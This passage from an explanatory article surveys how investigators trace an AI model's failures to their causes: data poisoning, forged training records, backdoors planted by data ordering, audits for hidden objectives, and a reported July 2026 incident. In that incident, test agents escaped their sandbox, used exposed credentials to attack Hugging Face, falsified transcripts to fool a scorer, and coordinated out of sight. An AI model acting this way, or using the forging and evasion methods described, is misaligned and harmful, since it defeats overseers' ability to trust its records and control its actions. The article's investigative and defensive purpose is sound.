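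The researchers obtained a similar result with a teacher that had developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's answers, but a student trained on those answers still gave harmful or hostile responses to almost 10% of a set of open questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

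The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers explain this by showing mathematically that if the two start with the same weights and the teacher's are then changed slightly, training the student to imitate the teacher on any input, by a small enough step, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will usually move them closer. The numbers carry traces of how the teacher's weights or instructions affected its output, and those traces influence only a model with nearly the same weights. This makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for the insecure code from R1-distill-llama-70B, because Llama and R1 did not start with the same weights.

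An investigator can still prove that the lists caused the student's preference the way the researchers did, by training another student on lists from a teacher with no instruction about owls. But each list probably contributes very little, so it would make no sense to single out a few as the cause. The original cause is the first teacher's instruction, which appears nowhere in the student's training data. To find it, the investigator needs to know which model generated the lists and what instructions it had.

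### From a document to its author

Even a perfect attribution method would give the investigator only a list of training examples. Linking those examples to a person requires records of where each one came from, who had access to it and when it changed. Shan and colleagues say that these records must be accurate and hard to tamper with, and that a human reviewer should confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

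The current owner of a web page may not have written what a model learned from it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and everyone who uses one downloads the pictures again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that somebody could buy expired domains on such a list and replace the pictures. The person who made the original picture would have had no part in the poisoned one.

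An attacker could also frame an innocent supplier by designing a failure that the method traces to them, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they didn't test it. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports a failure to UTrace is honest, and note that a dishonest user could report a failure chosen to incriminate a contributor.

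When FLForensics correctly identifies a "malicious" participant, it identifies the account or device that sent the harmful updates. Jia and colleagues allow for attackers who create fake participants or take over genuine ones. A hospital whose computer sent poisoned updates might be the attacker or another victim, and an investigator would learn more about which it was from login records than from the model.

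## Can training records prove how a model was made?

The investigator in the last section trusted the list of training data. In practice, the list usually comes from the company that trained the model, and that company may itself be under suspicion.

Suppose the company has kept a complete and genuine training record. It contains the data, their order, the settings, the random numbers, and a checkpoint from every few steps. An investigator can load one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches that follow it, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the results match at every checkpoint, training on the listed data produces the finished model from the starting weights, and nobody edited the weights along the way.

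A genuine record also helps investigators build the comparison model they usually lack. They can go back to the checkpoint before a suspicious batch, replace the batch and continue training, which takes less computation than retraining from the start.

### Forging a record

Imagine a model with a single weight w that predicts wx for an input x. Its loss on an example (x, y) is (wx − y)², so the gradient is 2x(wx − y). A company trains it on batches of two examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4). Their gradients are 2(w − 2) and 2(w − 4), which average 2(w − 3).

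The company then writes in the record that every batch contained (1, 3) twice. That example has a gradient of 2(w − 3), so the false batch has the same average gradient as the real one at every value of w. With a step size of 0.1, training on either batch moves w from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on. An investigator who repeats the run from the false record will reproduce every checkpoint exactly.

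*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls this forging. The paper studies machine unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of a person's data from a model at their request. A company that had removed nothing could forge a record in which the person's data never appear.

Their definition allows for small errors. A record is valid if, at every step, the recomputed weights are within a distance ε of the recorded ones. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. A forger keeps the recorded weights and looks for other data that reproduce them to within ε at every step.

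Large batches make this easier. If σ² measures how much the update varies from one example to another, the average update from b random examples has at most a σ²/(bε²) chance of being ε or more from the overall average. Two large batches from the same source are therefore likely to produce similar updates. For any ε above zero, some batch size is large enough, but it may be impractically large. If σ² were 0.0001, batches of 1,000 would be within 0.001 of the average at least 90% of the time, but getting within 0.000001 as reliably would take batches of a billion.

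The proof also assumes that the real and substitute examples come from the same source. This holds when a company replaces one customer's photograph with another's, but not when it replaces poisoned pictures with clean ones, because the poisoned pictures push the weights in a different direction on average.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small MNIST digit classifier. They chose training steps whose batch contained a particular image, drew many random batches without it, and kept the one that led closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶. It was still below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. The forger has to compute one training step for each candidate batch.

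They conclude that nobody can attribute a model's failure to particular data without stronger assumptions about the training process, for example that it makes forging impossible. How far this applies to a real investigation depends on how small an ε the investigator can require.

### How exact does a match have to be?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) requires an exact match. It gives conditions that anyone with a checkpoint can test efficiently, and proves that the training step at that checkpoint can't be forged if they hold. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that all 25 checkpoints tested from a digit classifier were unforgeable, as were all 30 from two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Thudi and colleagues' method would have classed such checkpoints as forgeable because it allows a small error.

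Repeating an honest training run doesn't always produce exactly the same model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training software often uses auto-tuning, which tries several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest. That can change the order from one run to the next. Baluta found that differences as small as 10⁻¹⁴ made two runs diverge over five passes through the data. Investigators therefore check a record step by step instead of comparing only the final weights.

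Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). The table gives the approximate size of the largest honest error for a digit classifier with batches of 100, using two models of Nvidia processor.

| | Same processor model for training and checking | Different processor models |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
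| Auto-tuning off | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

An investigator with the original kind of hardware and software can therefore demand an exact match, provided auto-tuning was off. If the investigator lacks that hardware, an honest company's record would fail a limit of 10⁻⁸. It would pass a limit of 10⁻⁶, but so might the best forgeries that Thudi and colleagues reported.

When Suliman and colleagues tried the published forging methods, most of the forgeries were much cruder. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats they tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format that saves computing time, the errors were still about 100 times too large. The closest forgeries replaced one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, and their errors were about the same size as the noise or ten times larger.

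Forging a single example was easiest when the model's loss on it was already low, because such an example barely changes the weights. This helps a forger hide poisoned pictures late in training, after the model has learned them. But the forger also has to replace those pictures in the early passes through the data, when they change the weights most.

A forger could try inventing examples instead of searching for them. For networks made up only of fully connected layers, Suliman and colleagues prove that this can't work with batches of one, because no two different examples with ordinary labels have the same gradient. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes, but the known methods for constructing them don't keep pixel values within the range of a real image, and some also produce labels that mix several categories. The toy case was easy because its labels could be any number.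 Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding valid substitutes may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that in linear regression, the single examples that exactly match a given non-zero gradient form a set of measure zero, so an example picked at random has zero probability of matching. But a forger would choose examples deliberately. In the toy model at w = 0, every example with xy = 3, such as (3, 1), has the same gradient as (1, 3). These examples form a curve, which has zero area but contains infinitely many points. At the next step, however, w is 0.6, and the gradient is 4.8 for (3, 1) but −4.8 for (1, 3). A forger who relied on such matches would need a new substitute at every step, and a dataset that kept changing would look suspicious.

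### Clean data in a malicious order

A training record can list the right data and still omit the cause of a model's behaviour, because the order of the data also affects the result. If the toy model trains on one example at a time, (1, 2) followed by (1, 4) moves w from 0 to 0.4 and then to 1.12. The opposite order moves it to 0.8 and then to 1.04. In a large network, an attacker can exploit thousands of such differences.

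In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the software or disk that supplies examples during training. Changing only the order of the batches reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%. Rearranging the pictures among the batches reduced it to 31% or less. Every picture was genuine, and the model saw each one once per pass.

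To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some pictures but never shows them to the model. The attacker calculates how training on them with a false label would change the weights, then tries 300 random batches of ordinary pictures and supplies the batch with the most similar effect. Thudi and colleagues adapted their forging method from this attack, but the forger uses it to find clean data to write in the record rather than to train on. The attacker's task is easier than the forger's because the model only needs to learn the backdoor, not reach particular weights.

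The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with batches of 32.

| Training data | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures in random order | 10.9% | 79.6% |
| Pictures with the trigger and false labels | 99.7% | 73.3% |
| Clean pictures chosen by the attacker, flag-like trigger | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| The same, without access to the model | 56.3% | 80.2% |
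| Clean pictures chosen by the attacker, trigger of white lines | 33.9% | 78.0% |

The attack therefore depends heavily on the trigger, and both triggers were large, affecting about 30% of the image. The 91.0% success rate also varied widely with the label the attacker chose. The backdoored model was still about as accurate as the clean one on ordinary images.

Shumailov and colleagues' statement that the attacker changes only the order of the data is true of the attacks that damage accuracy, but the backdoor attack also repeats some pictures and may leave others out. A record of how often each picture was used in training might therefore expose the backdoor attack. To expose an attack that uses every picture once per pass, investigators need a record of the exact batches, the rule that was supposed to select them, and the random numbers used in the rule. They can then repeat the shuffle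 and check whether it gives the recorded order.

### Who supplies the random numbers?

A computer usually generates its "random" numbers from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Repeating the shuffle from the seed shows that the company followed its rule, but not that it chose the seed fairly. The company could have tried thousands of seeds and kept the one that produced the most useful order. The starting weights also come from random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoor depended on tampering with such numbers.

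The company and an outside verifier can prevent this by choosing the seed together. The company first publishes hashes of its dataset and of a long secret number, which fix both without revealing them. The verifier then announces a random number, and the company reveals its secret number. The two numbers together determine the seed. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose its number at random, but the company must not be able to abandon the process and start again when it dislikes the outcome.

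*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also requires the company to commit to its seed before training. This makes forging harder too, because a forger can no longer choose which examples belong in which batch. The commitment can't be made after training, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of using a training record as evidence, in order to settle disputes about who owns a model. The real trainer has a record of checkpoints and batches, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps to check the record. A thief who has only the finished model would have to invent a record that leads to it. This should take at least as much computation as training a model, because gradient descent is hard to run backwards.

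*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how someone who has stolen a model can produce a valid training record with much less computation than training the model takes. In a hypothetical example, the verifier repeats a training step and accepts it if the result is less than 0.01 from the recorded checkpoint. The thief invents a chain of checkpoints that ends at the stolen model, each 0.005 from the next, and adds noise to some public pictures until training on them hardly changes the weights. When the verifier loads one checkpoint and trains on these pictures, the result is still about 0.005 from the next checkpoint, so the step passes.

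*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a simpler attack, in which the thief claims to have used a step size so small that any data would pass. According to Suliman and colleagues, both attacks require the thief to know the verifier's error limit in advance. Zhang and colleagues' attack also fails when the record contains checkpoints at short intervals, and a tiny step size would be suspicious.

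The greater difficulty for an investigation of cause is that proof-of-learning was designed to stop people who steal models. A thief lacks the real training record and gains nothing by faking one if that takes more computation than training the model. A company accused of planting a backdoor already has the real record, needs to change only a few steps, and may be willing to spend a great deal to do it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that attackers are economically rational and designs the checks so that cheating is unprofitable. That assumption is reasonable for the cryptocurrency miners whose useful computation it aims to verify, but a saboteur may have reasons other than money to cheat.

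### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the verifier should catch a false dataset even if the company spends more on faking the record than it spent on training. The company hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that the model learned from the listed data.

Checkpoints saved during training can help show when a language model was trained on a passage, because the model predicts the passage unusually well just afterwards and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage. If the loss on unseen text stays at 3.0 while the loss on a passage falls from 2.9 at one checkpoint to 2.6 at the next, memorisation has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, which suggests that the model was trained on the passage between the two. In GPT-2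 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, memorisation was on average highest at the checkpoint right after training on the data, and the effect was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

The verifier can also estimate how much of the listed data the company skipped. They find the jump in memorisation that 10% of unseen passages fall below, then work out what percentage of the listed passages also fall below it. If 1% do, the company probably skipped no more than about a tenth of the passages (1%/10%). If 5% do, it may have skipped up to half.

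These checks need only a small sample of the data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that they can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in training. For stronger evidence, the verifier also repeats a few suspicious stretches of the training. Repeating all of it would be too expensive to do often, because a government that checked every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

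Choi and colleagues say that their methods caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning, but are not provably robust. They also say that a check that uses little computation will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples. This is a serious limitation for detecting backdoors, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create one. A company could truthfully list all its data except those documents, and every listed passage would still show the expected memorisation.

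Spot checks by retraining would probably miss poisoned documents that a company left out of its training record. Suppose the record covers 10,000 stretches of training, and the company omitted poisoned documents from four of them. A verifier who retrains 100 stretches at random has about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the four. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to retrain more than half of the stretches. Even after picking one of the four, the verifier would detect the omission only if the missing documents changed the weights by more than hardware noise does.

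### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to sample. The company publishes hashes of the dataset and the finished model, then produces a short proof that the agreed procedure, run on that dataset, yields that model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the data or the weights, so a competitor could check it. The calculation uses whole numbers with exact rounding rules, so a forger can't pass off changes as hardware noise.

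The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove that one training step had been carried out correctly, for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16. At that rate, a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures would take about a month. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second. Commercial language models have thousands of times as many parameters, so proving their entire training this way is far from feasible.

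More recent work tries to prove less. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers zero-knowledge proofs that a company has unlearned particular data. It defends against the two published ways of forging a batch, but forgers may find another. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose certifying that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted original only in permitted ways. A certificate might show that the changes stay within a limit on their total size, the number of weights changed, or their rank, which measures how many independent patterns they combine.

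Such a certificate would let the buyer of a fine-tuned model rule out an extensive undeclared change, but it would be less useful against a small, precise one. Lazarus planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, a change that might well fall within a limit loose enough to allow ordinary fine-tuning.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that a particular program received particular data and produced a particular result. An attestation of a training run could support the same claim as a cryptographic proof, while slowing training much less.

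Anyone who checks an attestation has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, using a device that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to a server's memory. It also broke the protection on AMD processors. An attacker with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never took place. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company that trains in its own data centre already has. An attestation is stronger evidence if the machine belongs to a cloud provider with no stake in the dispute.

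### Signatures and ingredient lists

The simplest remedies document a model's supply chain but don't prove how it was trained. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its tool for signing all of a model's files together. When the Caffe model's checksum didn't match, a signature would have let users check whether the owner had approved the new file.

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, earlier models and software that went into a model. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, these lists show which models to examine first. Including a hash of each item helps to detect later changes, such as when an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces an image hosted there. But the supplier writes the list, so a supplier who poisoned the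 model can leave out the poisoned data.

If a company publishes a signed hash of its training record every day, the record becomes harder to rewrite after an accusation. The company would have to forge it before knowing which data anyone would ask about, which would be difficult if the accusation were an unexpected copyright claim. A saboteur could do this more easily because they know from the start which examples to hide.

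### Following the procedure and doing no harm

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that a company followed a procedure. The road-sign classifier had 100 poisoned pictures in its training data. The company could prove that it used exactly the dataset it received, shuffled it with a fair seed and applied the agreed settings, and the classifier would still mistake a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign. The proof would show that the company hadn't edited the weights or manipulated the order of the data. It would also make poisoned pictures a much more likely cause, and the investigator could then look for them with the methods from the last section.

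A failed check does not prove harm, because an honest company may fail after losing a checkpoint, updating its software or selling the processors it used for training.

An investigator who still doubts a record after it passes a step-by-step check can repeat the earlier test, training new models on all the listed data but with new random numbers. If the trigger works only in the original model, the company may have left some data out of the record, or the backdoor may depend on the order of the data or the starting weights. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator can keep the recorded starting weights and change only the order, then keep the order and change only the starting weights.

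## What do investigators find when they look for a cause?

People who investigate a real model seldom learn whether their answer was right. Researchers can check the answers in an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

### Games with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write whatever a reward model would score highly, even when users would not want it. A reward model automatically scores answers during training. They first trained the language model on invented documents that described faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those faults, and finally not to admit what it was doing. It also exploited faults that appeared only in the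 documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect.

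Four teams are too few to show whether access to the weights, access to the data or the teams' own skill explains the difference in their results. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents that openly discussed faults in reward models, and a team that thought of the right words could search for them. The poisoned pictures in the road-sign example have no accompanying text that explains the fault.

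Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the same problem to an AI agent. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many attempts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Each copy then received one of two kinds of training against confessing, giving 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

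The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. Another model counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
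|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and unusual prompts that the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and many openings of answers, written by a helper model, for the suspect to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat and many prompts from a helper that made the suspect write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many pieces of plain text from a helper for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
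| Chat and a change to the suspect's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified an animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the summaries, it identified the animal welfare behaviour 37 times and deference 41 times.

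White-box access helped less than better prompts did. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. This is consistent with the result of the 2025 game, because the successful teams there also had the training data, which none of the AuditBench tools provided. The best prompts also required more access than an ordinary customer has, because they removed the markers that show who is speaking, which a chat window doesn't allow.

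How a model acquired a behaviour strongly affected the chance of finding it. When the agent could give the model plain text to continue, it succeeded in more than 82% of investigations of models trained on documents. Most of this tool's advantage disappeared for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. A failed audit is therefore hard to interpret if the investigator doesn't know how the model was trained, because they can't tell which success rate applies.

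All 56 models had a planted behaviour. An agent that has to name ten behaviours will also name ten for a clean model, and the success rates don't show how convincing those ten would look. Even with the best tool, if the ten predictions were all different, fewer than 6% of them would be right. That is acceptable when somebody already knows which behaviour was planted. In a real investigation, a person would have to test each prediction, and might find that a predicted behaviour, such as flattering users, also appears in a clean model.

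AuditBench also scores the agent only on identifying what a model does, not on working out whether the behaviour came from documents or conversations. That distinction would matter to someone choosing between two data suppliers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had a known cause against which to check explanations of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software, to measure how dangerous its models could be. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they left messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, found a way onto the internet, and used login credentials that other people had left exposed.

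Outsiders studying DeepSeek-R1 had only its weights, but OpenAI had the weights, the logs and the history of the training runs when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026, on the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked on the METR investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

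Matching records linked the agents to the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Its records also contained the address of OpenAI's software store and the same account at the outside service. This is strong evidence because the two companies kept their records separately, so an error or forgery in one set would not have produced a match in the other.

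METR used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board to reconstruct what the agents did. Each transcript records one agent's actions, their results, and the reasoning the agent wrote while working out what to do next. The investigators also spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers.

The investigators did not have most of this evidence at first. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later traced a sample of messages about the attack and estimated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors.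 For 93 of them, it found the exact action that wrote the message, and for six more it found a likely author.

The sequence of events is fairly well established. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that couldn't solve an exercise left a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and they had worked out how to generate the flag, the secret string that proved success in each exercise. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although according to METR, OpenAI was running no such check.

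On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day hundreds of others joined the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, which METR couldn't explain, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The exact timing is less certain because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and they could check the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Small errors don't matter for events hours apart, but they could change who seems to have discovered something first.

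### Records that the agents could alter

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests that an earlier search for deception had missed, and the investigators can't rule out subtler cases.

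OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if they refer to different logs, or if OpenAI's statement refers to attempts during training. An investigator would want to know which explanation is right.

The falsified results probably don't change the main account, because faking a command's result did not alter the message board, the other agents' transcripts or Hugging Face's own logs. The problem would be more serious in an incident with one agent and one log.

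### Why did the agents attack?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August. METR concluded that most of the agents were instead looking for information about how the scorer worked.

It reached this view partly by sorting the reasons that a sample of 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could have several reasons.

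| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

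The first two reasons are almost equally common, so these counts barely help to decide between the two accounts. METR's conclusion depends more on a second classification, which gave each agent one main motive. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or transcripts. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

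The AI agents that did the classifying ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Three people could not have read a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, but they could have had a different company's model classify the same 100 and compared the results.

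The agents' behaviour supports METR's account better than the counts do. They already knew how to generate flags, and many had concluded that their exercise was impossible, so a stolen answer would have helped them little. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise but would send the others information about the scorer, which agents looking only for answers would have had no reason to do.

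METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The motive affects which fix would have worked. If the agents attacked to get answers, OpenAI could have removed the incentive by keeping the answers out of reach, but if they attacked to learn how the scorer worked, telling them might have been enough. Nobody has reported rerunning the exercises with each of these changes.

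### Can written reasoning show a cause?

To test a model's written reasoning, researchers introduce a known cause for its behaviour and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on six tasks, each with a deliberate loophole. The model learned to use the loopholes more than 99% of the time, but in five of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

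When a model's written reasoning leaves out a reason, that is therefore weak evidence that the reason played no part. This weakens one of METR's more reassuring findings, that the agents hardly ever wrote about deceiving people rather than automatic checks. It matters much less for findings about what the agents did. For example, between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did.

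A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but it needs to write down a long plan, such as one for an attack lasting several days, in order to carry it out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this argument. The written plans in this case also match messages and actions that the investigators could check separately. Many agents tried to falsify their actions, but METR found none that tried to disguise its reasoning.

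An agent can state its real plan but give a reason that is only an excuse. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two plausible causes, the impossible task and the behaviour of its peers. To test whether the peers made a difference, an investigator could restart the run just before that sentence, remove the other agents' messages, and see how often the agent still continued. To test the other cause, the investigator could keep the messages and replace the impossible task with a solvable one. Each test would need many runs.

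METR couldn't run such experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. These measures made another attack less likely, but they also removed the best way to test what had caused this one. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised the lack of such experiments.

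### The cause in the situation

OpenAI's figures show that the exercises themselves mattered. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Some of that difference may be due to time. Agents stop once they solve their exercise, so those that can't solve it have more time to discover the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Separating the two influences would require giving agents with solvable and unsolvable exercises the same amount of time.

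"Unsolved" also doesn't mean quite the same as "impossible". METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the weakness the agent is told to use. If so, models must have produced correct answers to some of these exercises in another way.

After the incident, OpenAI ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment, a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. When it replaced the brief instructions used in research with the instructions and software that customers get, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. The weights presumably stayed the same, so the model's situation has a very large effect. But the company calls the experiments preliminary, doesn't name the model in its account, and changed the instructions and software at the same time.

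The original instructions already told each agent to use only the intended weakness and said that it would fail otherwise. According to METR, the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. So the customers' version must have done more than supply a missing rule.

An impossible exercise works a little like a trigger here, since it makes an otherwise rare behaviour much more likely, but nobody planted it. METR's understanding is that researchers had not deliberately trained the research model to misbehave, as they do with some models, and OpenAI had not meant to set impossible exercises.

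### The cause in training

A situation can bring out a tendency without having created it. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs for the origin of this tendency, and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. A model could plausibly learn from rewards like this to attack its surroundings.

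Agents had also found the message board before. In May, during training, one agent left a note in the same software store asking others to upload a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The research model was training during this period. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official tool that lets agents work together, since the model had learned that cooperation is useful.

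In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, attempts to access systems outside the task became more common over time. The more serious unauthorised messages, such as those sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, also rose sharply, although unauthorised messages overall did not become more common.

This evidence makes it likely that the cause lies in training, but it doesn't show how much each part of the training contributed. A model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it will get around obstacles more often even if it tries no more often than before. A search for successful attempts would then show a rise even though the tendency hadn't changed. The evidence also comes from the model's written reasoning, which Chen and colleagues found least informative about loopholes that training had rewarded. If the model wrote about its shortcuts more openly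 in some periods than in others, the measured rate would change even if the actual rate didn't.

Comparing models is also difficult because METR's report doesn't give the number of runs for each one. Only about 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which might suggest that the research model's special training in persistence and teamwork was the cause, but if Sol also had only 5% of the runs, the two models were equally likely to join. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain control of the store. More than one model therefore had the tendency, although all three may have learned it from similar tasks.

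Besides searching old transcripts, OpenAI could use data attribution, which might identify the rewarded examples that contributed most to the behaviour, and then test those examples by retraining. If OpenAI still has a checkpoint from before the notes appeared in May, it could train two models from it, one with the original rewards and one with no reward for cheating or improvised messages, and give both the same impossible exercises in a properly sealed system. It could test its explanation for the message board by training a third model without the official teamwork tool.

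In late July, METR called on AI companies to find out how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But its agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, covered seven questions about the incident that did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so METR was not in a position to ask about that.

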